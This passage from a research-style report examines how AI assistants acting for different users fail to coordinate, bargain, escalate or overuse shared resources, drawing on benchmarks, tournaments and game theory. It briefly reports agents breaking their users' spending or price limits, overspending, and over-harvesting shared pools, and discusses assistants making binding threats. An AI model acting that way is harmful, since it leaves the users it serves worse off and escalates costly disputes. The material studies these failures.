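*CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026), from Stanford, is the closest test of linked meetings. It gave each of five assistants a private calendar with 16 slots, most or all of them full. Assistants could move some errands for a penalty, but others were fixed. Five meetings arrived one after another, each for three of the five users. The assistants exchanged messages, and then each participant's assistant wrote the meeting into its own calendar. A meeting counted only if all three entries matched and the entries for every earlier meeting still matched. The researchers made sure that each set of calendars had a solution.

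Zou and colleagues tested seven models in mixed groups. They also ran older scheduling programs that send fixed types of message and contain no language model.

| Method | Meetings placed, all errands equally costly to move | Meetings placed, costs differ |
|---|---|---|
| Seven language models | 77–93% | 77–84% |
| Program that sends the organiser the cost of every slot | 100% | 100% |
| Program that sends only whether a proposal is possible | 62% | 63% |
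| Program that limits its offers to protect privacy | 46% | 49% |

The program in the second row needed two messages per meeting, while the models sent about three or more. This comparison is a little unfair to the models because they had instructions not to share their exact costs. The last two rows suggest that disclosure matters more than a tidy format, because both programs reveal very little and did worse than every model.

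Sending more messages didn't reliably produce less disruptive schedules either. Their content seems to have mattered more. When some errands were more disruptive to move than others, GPT-5.4 Mini caused by far the most unnecessary disruption. It proposed slots about as often as the other models, but mentioned its user's constraints or how disruptive a move would be in only 6% of cases, compared with 29% for the others. This kept more of its user's information private but gave the group less information for deciding whose errand to move. The benchmark assumes that assistants report truthfully, so it leaves out the false claims that differences in disruption might encourage.

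Newer models did no better in a study of larger groups. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving everybody with a team in which each user had a separate agent. In one setting, groups of 4 to 16 people shared a food order or a booking, and one person had a particular request, such as eating early because of medication. The single agent honoured the request about twice as often as the team.

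Agents usually sent the relevant requests, but these often went unread until it was too late. When a team placed an order or booking, the request had been sent to the agent placing it in 94–99% of runs, but that agent had read it before committing in only 47–67%. Teams honoured the request in 56–68% of runs where the agent had read it in time, compared with 19–36% where it had not. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its waiting messages rescued 73% of failed Claude Opus 5 runs when they were rerun, compared with 46% when they were rerun unchanged. Not every failure was pure miscoordination, because people's requests partly competed for the same money or table, but leaving a message unread is a coordination failure even when interests conflict.

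In a second setting, callers' agents had to fit urgent patients into a clinic's full calendar and rebook whoever they displaced. When each patient's details came in a single call, teams running GPT-5.6-sol succeeded 93% of the time, close to the 97% for a single agent. When the details came in over several calls, the teams' rate fell to 57%, while the single agent's fell only to 93%. Both used the same model, so most of the teams' drop came from spreading the facts across agents.

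### Will better models remove the problem?

Hammond and colleagues expected miscoordination to shrink as models became better at communicating, and good evidence supports this. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?*, had pairs of agents with private information agree on everyday plans, such as a time for a small celebration. Each agent then recorded the plan separately. A program checked that the records matched and suited both people, and a language model checked that the conversation supported the records. When each model was paired with the same small model, Qwen3-8B, the success rate was 20% for Qwen3-8B itself, 51% for GPT-4o, 81% for GPT-6 Astra and 83% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

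Much miscoordination is therefore incompetence, such as misreading two time windows as overlapping, and better models will probably keep reducing it. The remaining failures may be partly due to the weak partner. They can also be hard to spot. Across all thirteen models in the study, 36% of the conversations that scored at least 8 out of 10 for achieving their goal still failed the checks.

AI models' skill at working alone doesn't fully carry over to working with others. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) tested 32 models on mazes and found that strong solo performers did worse when paired with a copy of themselves. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) separated the difficulty of combining scattered information from the added difficulty of doing so with a partner. Across eleven models, working with a partner accounted for 80–86% of the loss. Both papers study teams with one goal, where coordination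 should be easiest.

In Hayler and colleagues' study, greater capability did not consistently help. Two fairly small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe strategy of removing the wall, while the far larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking switched on the lamp whichever animal it saw. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol did so far less often than the older GPT-5.2. The game allowed no messages, which makes it a harsh test for assistants that can normally write to each other.

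Some causes of miscoordination lie outside the model. A model can't work out by reasoning alone which of two equally sensible conventions a stranger's assistant follows, although a good model should treat the convention as unknown. Nor can it take account of an appointment that Ben never entered or a message that hasn't reached it. If two assistants commit at the same instant, only a shared rule about whose entry counts can settle the result.

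The promising remedies for these causes are common rules and better supporting software, such as the block on checkout. Hayler and colleagues gave their agents the same short text warning against arbitrary conventions, and the agents consistently removed the wall. In some other games, the text made them too cautious, and they kept choosing a safe fallback when they could have worked out a convention as they played. *MPAC* (2026) proposes a shared protocol for different people's agents to register and settle disagreements, and reports a trial in which three Claude agents planned a family holiday for a father, a mother and a child. The trial shows that the protocol can run outside software development, but gives little evidence that families would like the plans. A review of the research, *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), found no demonstrated method that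 reliably turns several people's preferences into a plan that is both workable and fair.

Privacy limits what any such rule can achieve. The scheduling program that placed every meeting did it by showing the organiser how inconvenient each hour was for everyone. Ana and Ben might happily share that much about a call, but they would be less willing if the other side could use the information to get a better deal.

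## Failed bargains between assistants

An assistant that hides information from a counterpart may get its user a better price, or it may lose the deal. Suppose a desk is worth $40 to its owner, so she gains by selling it at any higher price. A buyer values it at either $60 or $100. His assistant has the right figure, while the seller's assistant only has evidence that the two are equally likely. In either case, a sale can benefit both users.

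### The price a loyal assistant asks

If the seller's assistant can name one final price, and the buyer's assistant accepts any price up to the most its user would pay, only $60 and $100 are worth considering.

| Asking price | Buyer values desk at $60 | Buyer values desk at $100 | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | Sale | Sale | $20 | $20 |
| $100 | No sale | Sale | $30 | $0 |

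An assistant loyal to the seller asks $100. Half the time no sale follows, and the two users lose a trade worth $20. If the chance of a high-value buyer is q, asking $100 earns the seller 60q dollars on average and asking $60 earns $20, so the higher price is better for the seller whenever q is above one third.

As with the bicycle, the buyer's assistant can't solve this by stating the lower value, because the assistant of a buyer whose value is $100 would state the lower value too.

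The seller's assistant could also ask $100 first and come down to $60 after a refusal. But if the buyer's assistant expects this, it will refuse $100 even when its user would pay that much. The seller's assistant can get $100 only if it seems certain to stick to that price, and sticking to it loses the sale to a buyer who would pay only $60.

A marketplace could make every sale in this example go through by fixing the price at $50, which benefits the seller and both kinds of buyer. This works because the desk is certain to be worth more to the buyer than to the seller, but in most encounters neither side can be sure of that.

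### What no procedure can guarantee

The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, when both sides have private information, no bargaining procedure can secure every worthwhile sale without outside money. Their theorem concerns one seller, one buyer and one item, and it assumes that:

- each side has private information about what the item is worth to it, and the other side has only the odds;
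- the two values are independent of each other, and each can fall anywhere within a continuous range;
- the ranges overlap, so that a sale is sometimes worthwhile and sometimes not;
- both sides care only about their average gain in money.

The theorem states that no procedure can meet four conditions at once: a sale happens whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does, honesty is each side's best policy when the other is honest, neither side expects to lose by taking part, and no subsidy is needed. It covers haggling, sealed bids, mediators and anything else the two sides could agree to use.

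Paying both sides to be honest requires outside money. Suppose the buyer pays the seller's stated cost, and the seller receives the buyer's stated value. Neither can gain by misstating its figure, because that figure affects only whether the sale happens. But if the desk is worth $40 to the seller and $100 to the buyer, the scheme collects $40 and pays out $100, so somebody else has to supply the missing $60. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no scheme that achieves the same result can avoid a shortfall on average.

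The loss need not be huge. Suppose each side's value can lie anywhere from $0 to $100, with all figures equally likely. The assistants submit sealed figures, and the price is set halfway between them. In one equilibrium, the seller's assistant submits two thirds of its user's value plus $25, and the buyer's assistant submits two thirds of its user's value plus $8.33. If the seller values the item at $40, the seller's assistant therefore asks for about $52. A buyer who values it at $60 offers about $48, so no sale happens, while a buyer who values it at $100 offers $75 and pays about $63. A sale happens only if the buyer values the item at least $25 more than the seller does. This wastes about 16% of the possible gains, and with these odds no procedure that meets the other requirements can waste less.

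### Disputes that cost both sides

When assistants fail to settle a dispute, both users can end up worse off, whereas a failed sale leaves them where they started. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when a bargain could spare both sides the losses of war. The same question applies to disputes between a customer's assistant and a shop's.

Say a customer wants $100 back for a faulty chair and has a 60% chance of winning in court, where each side would spend $20. The customer can expect $60 − $20 = $40 from going to court, and the shop can expect to lose $60 + $20 = $80. Any settlement between $40 and $80 is better for both than going to court.

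According to *Rationalist Explanations for War*, essentially two mechanisms can explain why rational parties miss such a bargain. One is private information combined with a reason to misrepresent it. Suppose one customer in four doesn't mind court much, counts its cost as only $5, and so will refuse anything below $55. The shop's assistant can't identify these customers, because every customer has a reason to sound determined. Offering everybody $55 would cost the shop $55 per dispute. Offering $40 would cost it $50 on average, because three quarters would accept and the rest would sue. The assistant therefore offers $40, and a quarter of the disputes go to court even though a $60 settlement would have suited both sides.

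The other way a bargain can fail is that the two sides cannot commit to a deal they both prefer. The shop might offer to pay $60 next month if the customer drops the claim now. If the deadline for suing passes before then, the shop will have no reason to pay, so the customer's assistant should refuse unless something makes the promise binding.

Powell (2006) argues that disputes over indivisible things are commitment problems rather than a third cause of failure, because the two sides could settle them by chance if the loser would accept the result. Two people who both want the last concert ticket, for example, could toss a coin for it.

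### What greater ability changes

If both assistants were more capable, the seller's would work out the best price for the desk more reliably, but that price would still be $100, and the shop's would still offer $40. Better reasoning doesn't give either side a motive to be honest, or to keep a promise once keeping it would leave that side worse off.

But better reasoning can improve an assistant's guesses about its counterpart. If the seller's assistant could infer from past purchases how much each buyer would pay, it would charge one $60 and the other $100, and every sale would go through. The seller would take the whole gain, which gives the buyer's assistant a reason to hide that purchase history. Fewer deals would fail because the buyer had lost privacy, and a more skilled buyer's assistant could reverse the effect.

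The bargainer that profits most may not be the one that reaches agreement most often. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several language models and purpose-built statistical agents under identical conditions in a bargaining experiment with several players. The statistical agents gained the most, with aggressive proposals that the other players often rejected.

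### A tournament of 180,098 negotiations

For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) held a competition in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so they differed only in their instructions. In the first round, 254 agents negotiated over a used table. In the final, 197 agents bargained over a used chair, an employment contract and a rental contract. Each agent faced every other agent in both roles.

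Another model, GPT-4.5, rated every set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and separately for dominance (firmness in pressing one's own interests), so an agent could score high on both. The last two columns show how much an agent's average gain changed with ten extra points of warmth.

| Task | Ended in a deal | Change in gain, all negotiations | Change in gain, completed deals |
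|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 75% | +$1.20 | −$1.20 |
| Chair | 68% | +$0.60 | No clear change |
| Employment contract | 69% | +22 points | −7 points |
| Rental contract | 63% | +45 points | −18 points |

Warm agents reached more deals in all four tasks. They got slightly worse terms in three of the tasks, but the extra deals more than made up for this.

The chair task provides the clearest evidence of failed bargains. The seller could otherwise sell the chair to a store for $40, and the buyer could get a similar one for $120, so any price in between would have benefited both. The agents still failed to agree in about a third of the negotiations. On average, the two sides together gained roughly $55 of the available $80.

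In the contract tasks, agents could also trade concessions on one issue for gains on another. The two sides together earned about 4,300 points when they reached an employment deal and 1,000 when they didn't. The combined value of a completed deal varied little with the agents' style, so most of the lost value came from negotiations that ended without a deal.

The findings on dominance are less clear. Dominant agents got better terms in completed chair and employment deals. Vaccaro and colleagues write that dominance also raises the risk of impasse. In their main analysis, however, an agent's own dominance had no statistically significant effect on its deal rate in any task. In a further analysis of the table task, agents reached fewer deals when their counterpart was more dominant.

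Some agents could still be too aggressive. One, called "The Art of the Deal", had instructions to win by ruthless tactics, and its counterparts routinely walked away, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). In one negotiation over a chair, it turned down $120 and insisted on $140, although its only alternative was the store's offer of $40. The buyer left to buy the other chair.

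These results show a consistent association, but they don't establish that warmth itself caused the extra deals. People who wrote friendly instructions may also have written better ones. Warmth and dominance together explained only about 1% or less of the variation in what agents gained. The negotiations were also one-off, and Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, cautions in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives.

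After seeing their first-round results, people who entered both rounds made their agents less warm and more dominant on average. This style closes fewer deals, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that competitive pressure may have pushed users towards it.

### When no deal is the right result

A low deal rate is bad only if the missed deals were worth making. *PieArena* (2026), a negotiation benchmark, measures a party's walk-away point by the value of its best alternative. A rational negotiator should refuse anything worth less to it than that. For the desk, which its owner should never sell for less than $40, the cases look like this:

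| Buyer's limit | Result | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| $60 | No sale | Impasse: a worthwhile deal failed |
| $35 | No sale | Justified refusal: no price suited both |
| $35 | Sale at $35 | The seller's assistant broke its user's limit |
| $60 | Sale at $65 | The buyer's assistant broke its user's limit |

The last two rows would look like successes if we counted only deals. One buyer in Vaccaro and colleagues' chair task agreed to pay $126 for a chair and a small cushion, although it could have bought a similar chair for $120. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a worse case, in which an agent spent $900 on an iPhone for a user who had hoped to spend $500.

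*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) tested for both kinds of error. Five models, all released in 2025, played buyer and seller against each other and against themselves, for 15,000 negotiations in total. Each pairing bargained over 400 products where a sale could benefit both sides and 200 where it could not. Binding offers were separate from ordinary messages, so a program could check every deal against the users' limits.

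The models broke their own limits less than 1% of the time when a worthwhile deal existed. Sellers were more likely to break theirs when there was no such deal. With OpenAI's o3 as the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold below its limit in 11.5% of these cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%, while a copy of o3 playing the seller never did. A strong counterpart can therefore pressure a weaker assistant into a deal that leaves its user worse off than refusing would have.

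### Newer models reach more deals

When a sale could benefit both sides, the models in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament closed 86% to 98% of deals, averaged over their opponents. These rates are well above those in the MIT competition, although the tasks and instructions also differed. For example, the tournament's agents could look up each product's past high and low prices.

As a seller, o3 made the toughest opening offers, at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It still closed nearly 96% of its sales because it then lowered its price quickly, and it captured the largest share of the gain. Gemini 2.5 Pro conceded more slowly and had the lowest deal rate among sellers, at about 92%. Among buyers, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest and ended negotiations soonest, yet had the lowest deal rate and the smallest share of the gain.

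Flash failed more often when there was less to gain. It closed 90% of deals when the buyer's limit was in the highest fifth, but only 80% when it was in the second-lowest fifth. This fits the desk example, where the sale worth $20 fails and the one worth $60 goes through.

The same researchers also trained two small open models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Training on example negotiations roughly doubled the share of the gain they captured but reduced their deal rates. Further training by trial and error against GPT-4.1 raised the deal rates again but lowered the share they captured. The reward in that second stage did not distinguish a sensible refusal from a bad acceptance. Developers who reward an assistant mainly for closing deals could therefore teach it to accept poor ones.

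*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 13 models in 1,800 price negotiations each. It reports that leading models reach nearly all the feasible deals and differ mainly in how much they gain, how well they judge the counterpart and how reliably they follow the rules. But the counterpart was a simulator following fixed rules, which makes the comparison between models fair but shows less about two assistants trying to outguess each other.

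An earlier study, *LLM Rationalis?*, compared people with four language models and found that the models stuck to extreme positions whatever their bargaining power. It also found that better models were no better at negotiating. The later results cast doubt on this as a general rule, at least for reaching agreement on a price.

Competition in markets with many traders can also leave an assistant without a deal. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026) simulated a freight market in which shippers and carriers bargained in parallel before a matching system paired them. The match rate of one carrier agent, trained only in isolated negotiations, fell from 62% to 16% when shippers were scarce. A version trained against rivals stayed above 91% in every condition. With nine carriers and seven shippers, some carriers had to go unmatched, so a low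 match rate for one agent doesn't always mean that a worthwhile trade was lost. One language model, deepseek-r1:70b, matched only 2.5% of the time because its replies ran past the 90-second limit on the researchers' single-processor workstation.

### More options, mediators and proof

Assistants may eventually miss fewer deals than people do, because they can examine many combinations of price, date and extras and don't get tired of preparing. In the MIT competition, an agent instructed to rank the issues, set a walk-away point and assess the counterpart before bargaining placed in the 99th percentile for joint value. Completed deals varied little in total value, so much of this advantage probably came from reaching more of them.

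A neutral mediating program could also help if both assistants sent it their limits and it revealed only whether a deal was possible and at what price. With honest limits, such a program would have closed every chair sale in the competition. But users can gain by lying about their limits. If the program sets the price for the desk halfway between the two limits, a buyer who values it at $100 pays $70 by telling the truth and $50 by claiming a limit of $60. The program might inspect the assistants' instructions to catch such lies, but then the buyer could give his assistant a false limit.

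If a buyer could prove, rather than just claim, that the desk is worth only $60 to him, the seller's assistant would do well to sell at that price, or slightly below it to reward the disclosure. The assistant could infer that a buyer who offered no proof was willing to pay $100. Every sale would then go through, and the seller would get nearly all the gain. Buyers lose nothing if the seller would have asked everyone for $100 anyway. But if only one buyer in four would pay $100, a loyal seller's assistant that couldn't get proof would ask everyone for $60, so introducing proof would cost each high-value buyer $40.

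Proving what something is worth to a person is also hard. A signed payment mandate can show that an assistant may spend no more than $60 on a desk, but a buyer who values the desk at $100 can set the same cap.

Evidence for these remedies is thin where users' interests clash. The scheduling program that placed every meeting in Zou and colleagues' test relied on truthful reports. In the tournaments run by Vaccaro and by Bergemann, agents could send any message but could not prove their limits, and no mediator compared the two sides' limits. The high deal rates among newer models suggest that many impasses came from poor bargaining, which developers can reduce without such tools. But Bergemann and colleagues found that even the strongest agents missed some gains, and they cite Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem as the theoretical background.

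## Threats, retaliation and runaway loops

A dispute becomes much more expensive when each side keeps retaliating. Suppose the buyer of the bicycle finds a worn brake cable, and his assistant asks for $10 back. The seller's assistant refuses, so the buyer's assistant files a complaint with the marketplace. Filing costs the buyer $5, and the marketplace freezes the seller's account for a day, which costs her $15. Her assistant then files its own complaint, which costs her $5 and him $15. After two complaints from each side, each user has lost $40 in a dispute over $10.

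Escalation is a sequence like this one, in which each side's reply raises the cost to both. Private information can start it, just as it can prevent a sale, but the replies keep it going. Each complaint may look sensible on its own, because it costs $5 and prevents another $15 of damage if it makes the other side give up.

### Rita, Robert and the game of chicken

Disputes often start when both sides refuse to back down. In Hughes and colleagues' example, Rita loves Japanese food, Robert prefers Italian, and their assistants have to choose a restaurant for dinner. The assistants could agree on fusion cooking, or the faster one could book a split second earlier and insist that the other accept.

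Suppose each assistant can either hold firm for its user's favourite restaurant or yield, which means accepting a fusion restaurant if the other assistant yields too. If both hold firm, there is no dinner. The numbers below show how much each user values each outcome, with Rita's first.

| | Robert's assistant yields | Robert's assistant holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| Rita's assistant yields | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
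| Rita's assistant holds firm | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers race towards each other. The one who swerves looks like a coward, but if neither swerves, they crash.

There are two equilibria in which one assistant holds firm and the other yields, and each user prefers a different one. Both yielding is not an equilibrium, because either assistant could raise its user's payoff from 3 to 4 by holding firm. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each assistant holds firm half the time. If Robert's assistant holds firm with probability q, Rita's expected payoff is 4(1 − q) if her assistant holds firm and 3(1 − q) + q if it yields, and these are equal when q = 1/2. One dinner in four then ends in a clash, and both users average 2, although they would get 3 if both assistants always yielded.

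Rita's assistant can do better by committing first. It might pay for a non-refundable table at the sushi restaurant and send Robert's assistant the receipt. Robert's assistant can now get only 1 by yielding or 0 by refusing, so it yields, and Rita gets 4. Hughes and colleagues describe the classic version, in which one driver tears off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window where the other driver can see.

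The move works only if the other driver sees it in time. If both assistants pay for a table before either receipt arrives, they have committed both users to the worst outcome.

### Why users would want the fastest assistant

The numbers for the dinner show why competition between developers over commitment could leave everyone worse off.

If a premium assistant could commit instantly, it would always get its way against an ordinary assistant, so its user would get 4 and the other user would get 1. If two premium assistants met, both would commit before seeing the other's message in a share c of encounters, and both users would get 0. In the rest, each assistant would have an even chance of committing first. Each user would therefore average 2.5(1 − c) across all encounters between premium assistants.

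If c is 30%, that average is 1.75. If Rita has a premium assistant, Robert would still rather have one too, because an ordinary assistant would get him only 1. But both of them would have averaged 2 if neither had bought the premium version. In general, each user does better by buying it as long as c is below 60%, but if both buy it, they end up worse off than if neither had whenever c is above 20%.

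People who deal with each other repeatedly have reasons to hold back, since Robert can phone Rita himself or refuse to make plans through her assistant again. Hughes and colleagues warn of a slower harm, in which Robert comes to feel coerced and trusts Rita less, though neither realises that her assistant is the cause. They think the damage may be small when friends are choosing a restaurant, but they would have serious misgivings if Rita and Robert were elected representatives dividing public money between education and social care.

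A threat is a commitment to harm the other side unless it complies. Say a customer's assistant demands $100 from a shop and threatens a campaign of complaints that would cost the shop $300 and the customer $20. If the shop refuses, carrying out the threat would only cost the customer $20, so an assistant that was still free to choose would drop it. But if the shop can see that the assistant has bound itself to go ahead, the shop loses less by paying, even if the customer's claim is groundless. A successful threat may leave no trace except a refund. If the shop's assistant has already bound itself never to pay under threat, however, the campaign goes ahead and both sides lose money.

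Hammond and colleagues list extortion and rigid or mistaken commitments among the risks of stronger commitment. An assistant that misreads Rita's calendar and pays for a table on the wrong night can't take the commitment back when Robert's assistant points out the error. One remedy they list is limiting how far agents can bind themselves.

These arguments are mostly theoretical. The ruthless agent in the MIT negotiation competition lost deals, but it had no way to prove that it would never back down.

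### Commitments that make yielding safe

Commitment can also solve the problem it creates. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. An equilibrium between such programs is called a program equilibrium. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) describes Tennenholtz's central example, a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and otherwise defects.

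In the dinner example, the equivalent rule is "yield if the other assistant's program is identical to this one, and otherwise hold firm". If both users submit it, both assistants yield and each user gets 3. If only Rita submits it, her assistant holds firm and Robert gets at most 1. Neither user can gain by switching programs, so the compromise is now an equilibrium.

Cooperating only with exact copies is fragile, because two programs that do the same thing but differ by one space would refuse to cooperate. Oesterheld proposes a program that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise simulates the other program and does whatever it would do against it. The small probability keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever. The chain of simulations eventually ends in cooperation, so the programs can cooperate even if they are written differently.

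Assistants built on the same model might be able to cooperate without reading each other's code. Hammond and colleagues describe an argument that an agent facing a near-copy of itself should expect the copy to make the same choice. In the dinner example, the only possible outcomes would then be 3 each if both yield and 0 each if both hold firm, so the assistant should yield. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Acting on it is also risky for Rita if Robert's assistant runs on the same model but has private instructions to hold firm.

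A deeper limitation of program equilibrium is that it supports too many agreements. Either user can be sure of at least 1 by yielding, and programs can enforce almost any feasible deal that gives both users more than that. Rita's assistant could propose a pair of programs that choose sushi nine times in ten, which gives Rita 3.7 on average and Robert 1.3. Robert does better by accepting this deal than by facing an assistant that holds firm. The two assistants could therefore end up fighting over which programs to use.

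### Making the clash less costly

A coin toss between sushi and pizza would give each user 2.5 on average, more than the 2 they get in the mixed equilibrium. They may still reject it because each may expect the other to back down, as Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*. If Rita expects to get 4, a coin toss looks like a loss to her. Each side also has a reason to feign this confidence.

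In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) look for agreements that avoid this argument. A safe Pareto improvement changes the representatives' instructions so that every user is at least as well off, however the representatives would otherwise have played, which means users can agree to it without predicting who would have won.

In the paper's main example, two countries both want an oil-rich desert, and each has a representative decide whether to claim it. Normally each representative would either send an army or hold back, and if both sent armies, there would be war. The countries instead tell their representatives to make any demand through a political leader instead of an army, and to treat a clash between two such demands as if it were as bad as war. The representatives then face the same strategic problem as before and should make the same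 choices, but a clash no longer kills anyone.

The instruction to treat a harmless clash as a disaster is essential. Suppose Rita and Robert agree that a coin toss will decide whenever both assistants hold firm. If the assistants treat the toss as worth its true value of 2.5, holding firm becomes the best choice whatever the other does, and every dinner ends in a toss. Rita would then have reason to object if she had expected to win. If both assistants instead act as though a clash were still worth 0, they hold firm as often as before. In the mixed equilibrium, each user's average rises from 2 to 2.625, because the one dinner in four that used to fail now yields 2.5.

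DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, build the same idea into programs and call it renegotiation. The programs first compute what their ordinary strategies would do. They replace the result with something better for both only if those strategies would clash.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld extend the method to cases where no harmless substitute is available but players can pay each other. Their example is a version of chicken in which each player loses 9 if they clash. The second player can also concede completely, which gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. The second player would not normally do this, because ordinary yielding is always better for them. With payments, the players can share the 8.

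| What the players choose | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| First holds firm, second yields | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First yields, second holds firm | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both yield | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Both hold firm | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |

In the first row, for example, the second player concedes and the first pays 3 out of the 8. Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players' incentives keep the same shape. A player who expected to win 5 still gets 5 and has no reason to refuse. When both hold firm, a random draw decides whether they really clash, with probability 5/12, or both yield, for an average payoff of −2 each. The clash has to remain unpleasant because holding firm would otherwise become more attractive than before.

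All these schemes require each side to verify what the other has agreed to. Otherwise, Rita could profit by secretly telling her assistant not to fear a coin toss, because it would then hold firm every time. Verification is difficult because an assistant's behaviour depends on a large model and private instructions, which are much harder to check than a few lines of code. Making assistants transparent enough to verify would also make their threats more believable. Safe Pareto improvements are a promising theoretical answer to clashes between assistants, but there is no evidence yet from working products.

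### How replies feed on each other

In a feedback loop, the result of one step makes the next step larger or more likely. Retaliation is a simple example. Suppose two assistants retaliate against each other, and the first hostile act does $1 of damage. If each reply does 10% more damage than the act before it, the fiftieth reply does about $117 and the total damage is nearly $1,300. If each reply does 10% less, the total never exceeds $10.

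Those fifty replies would take two people seven weeks at one reply a day, but two assistants a little over eight minutes at one reply every ten seconds. Faster replies don't change the total, but they leave less time for anyone to notice that a $1 quarrel has become a $1,000 one.

Simple programs can produce such a loop. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2011 case in which two pricing bots on Amazon repeatedly adjusted their prices in response to each other until they were offering a biology textbook for $24 million. If one bot always sets its price 1% below its rival's and the other always sets its price 20% above, each round raises both prices by about 19%, and a $50 book passes $24 million in roughly 76 rounds. The real case harmed nobody, since no buyer was likely to pay that much.

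Bidding can escalate if losers don't get their money back. Say two users each value the last concert seat at $100, and the ticket site gives it to whoever pays the most for priority, with no refunds. One assistant has paid $60 and the other $50, so together they have spent more than the seat is worth. The trailing assistant can take the lead by paying another $20. If its rival then stops, its user gains $30 instead of losing $50. The rival can reason the same way, and so can an assistant trailing $100 to $110, because losing $20 is better than losing $100. An assistant can avoid this trap by fixing its total budget before it starts instead of judging each payment separately. In an ordinary auction, where losers pay nothing, bidding stops once it passes the lower of the two users' limits.

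The mass restaurant bookings that Hammond and colleagues describe can also reinforce themselves. With 100 diners and 120 tables, everybody eats if each assistant books one table. If each tries to hold two until its user decides, 60 diners take all the tables and 40 get none. The next week, the assistants of those 40 book earlier. Once most assistants do this, one that goes back to making a single late booking finds nothing left, so the habit persists even though everybody would be better off without it. Hughes and colleagues warn that cooperation can have tipping points like this, where a small change causes a collapse that only a larger change in the other direction can reverse. They also note that software that buys tickets in bulk for resale already distorts markets.

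A booking site could fail if assistants that received no answer kept retrying, since each retry would slow the site further and prompt more retries. A similar loop, which engineers call thrashing, can occur when programs compete for too little memory and the computer spends so much time swapping data in and out that it falls further behind.

### The flash crash of 2010

The best-documented runaway process among programs acting for different owners took place on the US stock market on 6 May 2010. Share indices began to fall rapidly at 2.32 pm, and by 2.47 pm a trillion dollars of market value had disappeared, according to Hughes and colleagues. Twenty minutes later, the indices had recovered most of their losses.

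Many experts blame automated trading programs. Under unusual market conditions, sales pushed prices down, and falling prices set off more sales. The cycle ended when an automatic rule called a circuit breaker paused trading.

The crash shows that programs each following their owner's strategy can together produce a result few of the owners would have chosen, and that a pause can stop it. It is weaker evidence about how often assistants will produce such results. Trading programs react within moments to one shared price, whereas most assistants handle separate errands and have no common signal. Assistants that all watch the same ticket sale would be more like trading programs.

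### What happens when agents share a lake

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) studied a slower loop using GovSim, a simulation in which five language-model agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chooses its catch, and then they all talk. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit. If the stock falls below five tons, the fishery collapses for good.

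The agents can safely take 50 tons a month between them, or ten each. If each takes 12, which is 20% too much, 40 tons remain and grow to 80. After another month of this, 20 tons remain and grow to 40. In the third month they try to take 60 tons again, which empties the lake.

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on the lake and on two equivalent problems, a shared pasture and a polluted river. GPT-4o did best, keeping the resource going for all 12 months in 53% of runs, while most models never managed it. Letting the agents talk reduced overuse by 21%. Adding one newcomer told to maximise its own profit cut GPT-4o's success rate to 33%. The agents did better when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everybody acted as they did.

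Several later models can sustain a shared resource. In Borah (2026), *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, four agents drew on a similar pool of money that doubled each round. When all four had equal power, GPT-5, GPT-4o and o3 kept the pool going in every run. Borah then let one agent move last and take as much of the remainder as it liked. GPT-5's success rate fell to zero, with the pool lasting fewer than four rounds on average, and o3's fell to 40%. GPT-4o, the oldest of the three, still succeeded every time. Models that share well as equals may therefore not show restraint when one agent has more power.

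Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, used the lake scenario again with eight models, and with agents that starved if they caught too little. The lake could supply 50 units a round and the five agents needed only 35, but just 52.5% of runs lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving. The rate ranged from 100% for GPT-5.4 Mini to 0% for Claude Haiku 4.5, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 60%.

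When agents could also propose binding rules and vote on them, the overall success rate rose to 75% and Haiku's to 80%. The overall gain was not statistically significant after Rehm corrected for multiple comparisons. When the lake shrank until it was barely large enough to feed everyone, or too small, the success rate fell to between 0% and 5%, with or without rules.

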